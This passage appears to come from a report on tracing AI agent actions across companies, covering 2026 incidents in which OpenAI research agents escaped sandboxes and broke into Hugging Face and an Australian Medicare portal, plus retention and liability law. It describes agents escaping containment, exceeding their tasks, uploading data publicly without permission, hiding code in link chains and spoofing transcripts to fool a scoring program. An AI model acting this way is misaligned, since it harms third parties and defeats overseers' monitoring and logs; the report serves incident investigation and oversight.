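The companies are also trying to combine monitoring with customer control. OpenAI offers a form of zero retention with automated safety checks, which requires customers to configure storage they control. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep monitoring data in their own cloud storage. In the meantime, AWS gives eligible customers zero retention for Fable models until the end of 2026. If these systems work as described, the operator's storage may become a better place to look for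 old prompts than the provider's.

Different retention periods can leave gaps in the record of a trajectory. OpenAI points out that data sent to an MCP server is subject to that server's own policy, so zero retention at the model provider does not make the customer-records vendor delete anything. Two months after the sales report, an investigator might find every customer lookup in the vendor's log but no copy of the prompts that led to them. Retention also depends on the product. Anthropic stores transcripts of local Claude Code and Cowork sessions for six years by default when its Compliance API captures them. If the manufacturer used the same model through its own software, Anthropic might keep the prompts for 30 days or not at all.

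### Reasoning that the operator can't read

An operator that saves every model reply may still be unable to read parts of the replies. Many models produce intermediate reasoning before they act. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return this reasoning encrypted, so the operator can read what the agent did but not the reasoning that preceded it. Some products, including six in the Index, show only a summary of the reasoning.

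In one of the cases that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026, an agent had already retrieved the correct data locally. It then uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without permission, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. An action log could show the upload, but an investigator who couldn't see the agent's reasoning would have to consider theft, hidden instructions from an attacker and a bug before working out that the agent needed a source to cite.

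In another case, several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had instructions to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. As a result, a company the operator had not chosen handled part of the agents' work.

An operator could store the encrypted reasoning and ask the provider to decrypt it after an incident. The provider would have to be able and willing, and under zero retention it would have no copy of its own. Readable reasoning would help the manufacturer look for the point where the agent decided to include pay figures, though this model-written text might not explain the action correctly.

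### Tracing an action to a responsible person

OpenAI's audit log records administrative events, such as changes to users, projects and access keys, but contains no prompts or responses. It could help the manufacturer find out who created the key that its agent used, but a key shared by the whole office would not identify the employee who asked for the sales report. The manufacturer's own software would have to record who made the request.

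Surveys of agent use don't show how many companies keep such a record. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A company with one small trial could truthfully give that answer. The figure may also be too high because McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

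Pan and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic also cites, surveyed practitioners and found that agents in live use tended to be simple and supervised by humans. Simple agents should be easier to trace, but even when a human supervises an agent, there may be no record of who it was. A better survey would ask each company to pick one of its agents' actions from the previous month, name the person who authorised it and produce the record. Managers asked only whether they could trace an action may well overestimate their systems.

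### An agent that neither study would cover

The AI Agent Index excluded companies' internal systems, so the sales agent would not appear in it. The agent would also be missing from Anthropic's API sample if the manufacturer bought Claude through Bedrock, where AWS handles the calls. Many ordinary business agents may be missing from both studies for the same reasons.

The companies also control much of the evidence. The Index depends on what developers choose to publish, and those that publish most may have the most favourable information to report. Anthropic chose which of its own data to analyse and release. No outsider could have done its study, which makes the study valuable but also makes its results hard for outsiders to check.

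If the sales agent had been in both studies, a reader would have seen its developer's published policies and perhaps one of its tool calls, in a sample of almost a million. Neither study collected the tool servers' logs, the layout company's records or the distributor's view of the upload. Incident reports, including those on the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI agents, start from particular runs, so they are more likely to connect such records.

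## Incident reports: two intrusions by OpenAI agents in 2026

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running for its own research broke into an Australian government website and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had made the models, set the tasks and run the machines the agents started from, so it held the model's reasoning as well as the records that the manufacturer and the cloud company hold separately in the sales case. These trajectories should therefore have been easier to reconstruct than most. But the agents ran without many of the safeguards and automatic reviews that OpenAI applies to its products, so the cases are poor evidence of how quickly a company would notice the same behaviour in a commercial agent.

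### The parties to the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents in the July case were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol.

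Several other organisations held part of the record or had a role in the response. The agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, so OpenAI held the activity records, not JFrog. A customer of Modal, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, had a related security test open to the public, and the agents took over that customer's sandbox and worked from it. Modal's own platform was unharmed. The agents also used public web services, such as a link shortener, and a user's account at a storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

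The dates below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosures.

| Date, 2026 | Party | What it recorded, noticed or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI | A security alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
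| 5 July | OpenAI | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory |
| 6 July | JFrog | It received OpenAI's report of a flaw in Artifactory |
| 9 July | Modal's customer | The earliest action that Hugging Face later recovered, mainly from logs in this customer's sandbox, took place at 02:28 |
| 9–13 July | Public web services and Organization 1 | Public links held pieces of the agents' code; the storage account held credentials and files |
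| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Its platform logs recorded the agents in its production systems, and it cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI | As a Hugging Face customer, it asked whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A security alert flagged unusual activity in its own research systems |
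| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They compared evidence and connected their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It publicly named its own models |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | It published a detailed reconstruction |
| 21 September | Hugging Face | Outside researchers told it about a list of public links that it had not known of |

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI held all the necessary records, but nobody had put them together. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though another team had seen an agent use it in May.

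OpenAI now runs more automated checks on its agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident closely.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security records and flag signals that deserve attention. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that took many thousands of actions. At the time of the disclosure, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, or even whether the model was commercial or one that anyone could download.

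OpenAI's first contact, on 17 July, was an ordinary customer's question about its data. The alert that led to the answer came two days later and concerned a separate set of actions, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed:

1. Investigators traced files from an earlier ExploitGym run to the account at Organization 1, which the agents had used to store material for their attacks.
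2. Among the files preserved from that account, they found Hugging Face credentials.
3. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion.
5. Hugging Face added that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's summary of OpenAI's conference talk, dates OpenAI's discovery of the incident to the request to cancel the credentials. The companies connected their cases by comparing credentials, a server address and an account name. They had no shared trace, so the incident can't show whether trace context would have worked.

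Trace context would probably have helped little here. The agents reached Hugging Face through services run by other people, who had no reason to forward an identifier from OpenAI, and the agents could have left the identifier out of requests they wrote themselves. They also coordinated by naming folders in Artifactory, which ordinary tracing would not have recorded as one agent giving work to another.

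The server address gave Hugging Face a clue to the operator, but OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found it. An investigator who saw the address could reasonably have taken OpenAI for another victim, because the agents had also broken into that server. OpenAI's internal records were needed to show that the attack had started at OpenAI.

Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before the two companies connected their cases. During that week, Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents, and it did not yet know that it needed to. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Tracing the agents to OpenAI sooner might have prevented this, but only if OpenAI had then stopped all its ExploitGym runs, not just those that attacked Hugging Face.

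### How Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a technical reconstruction of the intrusion. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox that the Modal customer had rented while it was stopping the intrusion. It worked out which commands and test submissions the log entries represented, then matched them with its own records from the data-processing machines and the customer API.

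The sandbox log was useful because it recorded steps that Hugging Face's own logs could not, as the agents had prepared their attacks and collected the results in the sandbox. If they had worked only from OpenAI's machines, the equivalent log would have stayed at OpenAI, and Hugging Face would have had to reconstruct the attack from the requests that reached its own systems.

Hugging Face's replay of the incident gives a total of 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how uneven the activity was:

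| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Most of these actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but an investigator still had to sort through them to find the ones that mattered.

The exact total covers only the actions Hugging Face recovered, and nobody knows how many there were in all. The company's first disclosure referred to the "full attacker action log", but the later reconstruction says that Hugging Face retrieved "some" of the agents' logs and deciphered "most" of the encrypted material. The logs it did not retrieve may have covered other actions, and some commands in the retrieved logs are still unreadable. Hugging Face also had no record of what the agents were doing inside OpenAI.

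The two companies' timelines also differ. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents ran their first recovered command with full control of the outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's report puts the first confirmed control of that kind at 11:34, more than seven hours later. The companies may have used different tests for control, or OpenAI may have lacked the earlier records. A shared identifier for each command would make it possible to check whether the two entries describe the same event.

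Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Without a suitable model that it could run itself, it might have been slow to understand the logs even if they were complete.

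### Evidence left on public websites

Some of the record was on the open internet for more than two months before anyone connected it with the attack. Three employees of the start-up Parse learned in September that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found a chain of shortened links, each containing a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The reassembled code was a program for exploring Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain mentioned OpenAI's Artifactory.

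Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the three and several other researchers then scanned millions of links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code or data. The agents had used hundreds of encoding formats, and the keys to some encrypted pieces were in other chains. The researchers told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later.

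Hugging Face had known about the agents' use of link shorteners but not about this list of links. It told the researchers that the links' contents duplicated material it already had. If so, the links added little to its investigation, but they let outsiders examine the attack without asking either company for access. The number of pieces can't be compared directly with the 17,613 actions, because an agent could have run a single piece many times or not at all.

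The link shortener therefore held a large part of the evidence, but its operator had no reason to know this and could have deleted the links in a routine clean-up. The shortener's records would not have shown whether a given program ran or what it returned. Only the agents' side or Hugging Face's logs could establish that.

### What the agents' transcripts showed

OpenAI had a record of the agents' reasoning as they worked, which nobody outside the company could have rebuilt. The company invited two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study that record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages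 and files from the agents' main message board.

The transcripts showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's logs recorded many actions from many short-lived sandboxes, but its reconstruction still refers to "the agent". Treating them as one agent complicates attribution because OpenAI had given each its own ExploitGym task, and many then took on work from other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that could be traced to a single coordinator. A log that tied each action to the agent's original task would have correctly shown where the agent started, but it would have been misleading about why the agent acted.

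The transcripts also pointed to a different motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already knew how to produce the right answer but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI described the search for solutions as a primary driver and also reported the agents' worries about scoring, so the two readings of the same transcripts differ in emphasis. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs would have had little chance of discovering the agents' concern about scoring.

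Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. An outside log can show that an action was unauthorised, but not that the agent had considered this first. An agent's reasoning doesn't always reliably explain its actions, but in this case it is more credible because it fits the messages and actions fairly well.

### Gaps and false entries in OpenAI's records

Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because resets of the agents' sandboxes had erased recent steps. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random, searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the week. The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against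 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Some entries were also false. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, and some learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were all small, obvious tests, and they acknowledge that they might have missed more skilful substitutions.

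OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this, saying that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers, but the report does not explain whether they are. Either way, an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with a record made somewhere the agent can't reach, such as Hugging Face's platform logs.

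Agents could also have altered the message board's records before OpenAI copied them for the researchers on 20 July, because agents had gained wide control of the surrounding systems the day before. Wijk and colleagues had seen no successful deletions and thought the agents had little reason to delete messages, so they considered it unlikely that much had been altered. They could not rule this out, because the transcripts from 19 July were outside the investigation.

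OpenAI set the period that the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it officially began on 26 June, though almost all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. They therefore could not assess OpenAI's response, the earlier warnings or the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. They took no payment.

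The researchers had to rely heavily on AI for the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and three people could read only a fraction of them in six days. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the material. Some of the agents under investigation had used the same model. The model made mistakes that took the researchers some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Like Hugging Face, the researchers first ran into safety filters, but OpenAI could switch them off for the researchers.

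*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues extensive activity logs, but they could not query the company's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the main research model again to test their explanations, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, which was a sensible safety measure.

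### The Medicare statistics portal

In the other case, the affected organisation was the last to find out. An OpenAI agent broke into an online service for Medicare statistics run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November 2026, after a senator's request, a minister released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how the agency learned of the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

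The agent had been asked to research medical spending. Like the agents in the July case, it was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it broke into the statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

| Date in Canberra, 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
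| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security team found the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff began testing whether the reported flaw was real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that it was | 88 |
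| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials had been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the intrusion in a review of what it described as billions of agent training and evaluation runs. It had the relevant record from the first day, but nobody had looked at it. It then took about four more weeks to tell the agency, possibly because the review had produced many cases that staff had to check first. In the email, OpenAI offered the agency's security teams a briefing and supporting evidence.

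The choice of inbox probably caused more delay. Hugging Face and OpenAI already had a business relationship, and they compared evidence on the day OpenAI found the credentials. Services Australia was an affected third party in the strict sense, because it had no contract with OpenAI and no agreed contact. Its staff received the message through the same channel as tips from the public, and its subject was a "security vulnerability". They treated it as a possible flaw to verify, which was reasonable for a tip but slow for a break-in that had already happened.

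Nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agency had noticed the intrusion on its own. The agency's first recorded step is finding OpenAI's email. Its logs may still have contained the agent's requests, since a server can record a request without anyone recognising it as an attack. The tests on 14 and 15 September showed that someone could break in through the flaw, but not who had done so in June or what they had taken.

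The agency initially had OpenAI's account of those details. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's transcript would be good evidence of the commands its agent sent and the answers it received. But the agency would need its own server logs from June to check that account independently, and by September those logs would need to have been kept for almost 12 weeks.

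The delay continued within the government. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. The incident later led to a government taskforce and a rapid review. An organisation's own procedures determine how soon a notice it has received reaches someone with the power to respond.

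### Stolen tokens and captured logs

Ordinary business software can produce the same split in the record without any misbehaviour by an AI model. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to the Salesforce accounts where they store customer records. In August 2025, someone who had stolen Drift's access tokens used these connections to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts, Google's threat intelligence team reported that month.

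Each company's Salesforce log attributed the thief's queries to Drift, an application the company had approved, because they used Drift's valid token. The log could show what had been taken, but a single company could easily have mistaken the queries for Drift's normal work. Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, were better placed to see the same pattern across many customers, and they cancelled the tokens on 20 August. The tokens were standing delegations, so they kept working outside any particular task or trace. A delegation identifier would not have exposed the theft if the thief could use it along with the token.

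In a more recent case, an attacker took over a company's server, installed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on it, and used them to break into other companies. The server's owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. According to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the folder contained the agents' full session logs, including the attacker's instructions, the tools used and the models' reasoning. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the security firm OpenAnalysis found evidence in the logs of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

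The attacker operated the agents and, as operators usually do, had the best record of the campaign. Each victim had a record of only its own part. Investigators obtained the complete logs because the attacker had left them on someone else's machine and the owner thought to save them. Hugging Face had similar luck with the sandbox, and OpenAI chose to search its old runs and disclose what it found about Medicare. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent intrusions in which a detailed record survived. They can't show how often an agent's actions went unnoticed or how often investigators found too little to identify its operator.

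## Legal duties to keep and hand over logs

Investigators in these cases depended on records that someone happened to keep and chose to share. The European Union's AI Act is a detailed attempt to require both record-keeping and disclosure. It also covers companies outside the EU that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

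The Act calls the operator a "deployer". It uses "provider" for the company that sells an AI system or puts it into use under its own name, which we call the agent's *maker* below. In the sales case, the maker is whoever sold the manufacturer its office agent, or the manufacturer itself if it built the agent. Model providers have separate duties.

### Logging rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and let the maker and the operator monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. For other systems, it doesn't mention trace identifiers, delegations or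 other companies' records.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to a system's purpose. Its wording allows the paper's demanding reading, but a maker could defend a much less detailed log until a regulator or a technical standard settles the question.

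Makers must keep these logs for at least six months under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for operators. Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. If the sales agent were high-risk, the manufacturer would have to keep the agent's log if it held one. The layout company would have no such duty for its own agent's log unless that agent was also high-risk. Neither article would cover the file server's log, because they apply to logs that the AI system itself generates.

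National authorities can demand access to a maker's logs under Article 21, and operators must cooperate with those authorities. Keeping logs for six months would often help. For example, OpenAI's notice reached Services Australia 12 weeks after the Medicare intrusion, when many model providers would already have deleted their copies of ordinary prompts.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

None of these logging duties applies yet. The amending EU regulation moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. If a system is already on the market by the date that applies to it, its makers and operators have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, they must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

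An office agent that its maker updates monthly would probably change enough to lose this exception, though makers may dispute which changes count as significant.

### Is the sales agent high-risk?

The listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, so a quarterly sales report probably falls outside them. A pay review could be covered, because the employment category includes some systems that evaluate staff or help decide their terms of work.

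Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of the system's maker. The manufacturer might do this by using its general office agent for pay reviews. The original maker would then have to supply technical documentation and access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system, as many makers probably will in their terms.

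### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the components covered and made breaches punishable by fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported these changes while lawmakers were still negotiating. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

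This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on records between companies. For a high-risk version of the sales agent, the agreements could require the layout company and the tool server suppliers to continue incoming traces, keep their spans for six months and hand them over on request. But the Act requires the agreements to cover only what the maker needs for its own compliance, and Article 12 does not clearly require a record of what happened inside a supplier's system. Each agreement also binds only the maker and one supplier, so neither the distributor nor an operator that bought its agent from someone else would be a party.

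The rule works poorly when an agent finds another company's agent during a task, because the companies have had no time to sign a contract. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that real supply chains are often much more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could include trace identifiers and retention periods.

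### Reporting incidents

Article 73 requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the general deadline as 15 days after the maker becomes aware of the incident, and two days in some cases. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the maker first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. None of these parties has to tell an affected third party.

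The reporting duty formally began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably covers almost no systems until December 2027.

Data protection law matters more in the sales case. The pay figures are personal data, so sending them to the distributor is a breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already binding. The manufacturer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the staff at risk. It must also document the facts, the effects and its response. *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* says that neither this duty nor the AI Act's replaces the other. The GDPR doesn't specify how much of the agent's trajectory the manufacturer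 must reconstruct.

### What model providers must document

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 53 requires technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. That documentation describes the model but does not record what it did for a particular customer.

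Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The article sets no retention period for prompts or transcripts. Providers can also report only the incidents they learn about, and Anthropic does not receive the prompts when a customer uses Claude through Bedrock.

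The AI Office has stronger powers over agents whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT Agent. With some exceptions, it is their only supervisor under the Act. The 2026 amendments let the Office inspect the maker's premises, copy its records and order it to keep any data needed to check compliance. A timely order could stop a routine 30-day deletion. For an agent built on another company's model, the AI Office usually supervises only the model provider, and a national authority supervises the agent's maker. The regulators may therefore have to combine their evidence too.

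### The Commission's inquiries into escaped agents

The intrusion at Hugging Face, and separate incidents in which Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations during testing, led to an early test of the Commission's powers. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

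Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission had both companies' replies and was still assessing them. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January and said the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisations in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

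Even before it opens proceedings, the European Commission can use *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) to seek the same access to a model that the provider's employees have, including access to the machines that host it. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's access to keep the evaluation confidential.

The companies may not have been under these duties during the tests. The Act excludes systems used only for scientific research, as well as testing and development before a system goes on the market, according to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover either company's incidents. Bloomberg's sources described the opposing view, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

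The text partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into a system that it puts into service, and that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. The lawyers can reply that a test run doesn't put anything into service, and that the reference to development applies only to models that a company later releases.

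The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which a few of the Hugging Face agents used, than for the research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the case for Sol depends on whether it was already on the EU market in July. If the exemption covers both models, the duty to report serious incidents would not apply to tests like this one.

### California, Singapore and Australia

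California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Under this narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive a scoring program, but OpenAI could argue that this does not qualify. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, so an affected company could not use that law to obtain one. The reporting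 law doesn't require operators or tool servers to keep logs.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends limiting what agents can access, keeping people accountable for them and monitoring them in use. The framework is guidance, so it gives no one a right to demand a record.

Australia has neither kind of rule yet. Information Age reports that the Medicare intrusion strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. Such a law would have to specify whether a company in OpenAI's position must give its evidence to the affected organisation, and by when.

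| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Who receives the record or report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Makers and operators of high-risk systems | Keep logs under their control for at least six months | National authorities, on request | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Agree in writing on information and access | The maker | Postponed to the same dates |
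| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, generally within 15 days | National authorities | Formally binding, with little to cover yet |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Model providers | Document the model; for the most capable models, also report serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | Binding |
| GDPR | The company responsible for the personal data | Document breaches and report most of them within 72 hours | Data protection authority | Binding |
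| California's frontier-model law | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State authorities | Binding |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that use agents | Follow recommendations on control and monitoring | Nobody has a right to it | Guidance |
| Australia's AI safety law | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Planned for 2027 |

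### Who has a right to the joined record

None of these laws requires anyone to assemble a single record of a trajectory that crosses several companies. A regulator could collect logs from each company it has power over, but the companies would not have to use matching identifiers. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission could use its powers over model providers to obtain OpenAI's transcripts, but those powers would not cover the sandbox log that Hugging Face recovered from a Modal customer.

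An affected third party has no right to the joined record either. It can complain to a national authority under the AI Act, and the AI Office can act on complaints about the agents it supervises. But in Commission proceedings against a model provider, the rules give the accused provider access to the case file. A company that builds on the model and has complained can give its views before the Commission closes the case. Hugging Face could therefore supply evidence against OpenAI without seeing OpenAI's transcripts.

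In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Pankki S* that the GDPR entitles people to find out when and why an organisation consulted their personal data. An employee whose salary was in the sales report could ask the manufacturer for the date and purpose of each consultation, which might force the manufacturer to work out why the agent opened the pay table. The right covers only a person's own data. If an unknown agent entered a company's server, the company would usually have to go to court to make anyone disclose a log, and would first have to find out whom to sue.

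## Liability when several companies contributed to the harm

Even a company that knows whom to sue has to prove what that defendant did wrong. Suppose the manufacturer in the sales case had bought its agent from a separate maker, and the agent had uploaded its report to a stranger's file server by using the wrong address, overwriting years of files. The stranger can show that the files are gone and that the upload came from the manufacturer. A claim against anyone else depends on why it happened, and at least five companies could have contributed.

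| Company | What the stranger might allege | Its likely answer | The record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the manufacturer) | It let the agent upload files anywhere | The employee gave the right address | The employee's request and the agent's permissions |
| Agent's maker | The agent didn't ask before overwriting files | The manufacturer switched that check off | The history of settings and the agent's log |
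| Model provider | The model made up the address | The wrong address was already in the prompt | The text of the model call |
| Tool server's owner | The server gave no warning | It carried out a valid request | The request and the server's reply |
| Cloud | It ran the wrong version of the model | It ran the version the customer chose | The cloud's log of model calls |

Once the text of the model call is gone, the stranger has little chance of proving a case against the model provider, even if the model did make up the address. The manufacturer is easier to pursue because the upload can be traced to it. When records are missing, the operator or the victim therefore tends to bear the loss, regardless of who was at fault.

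### The legal terms

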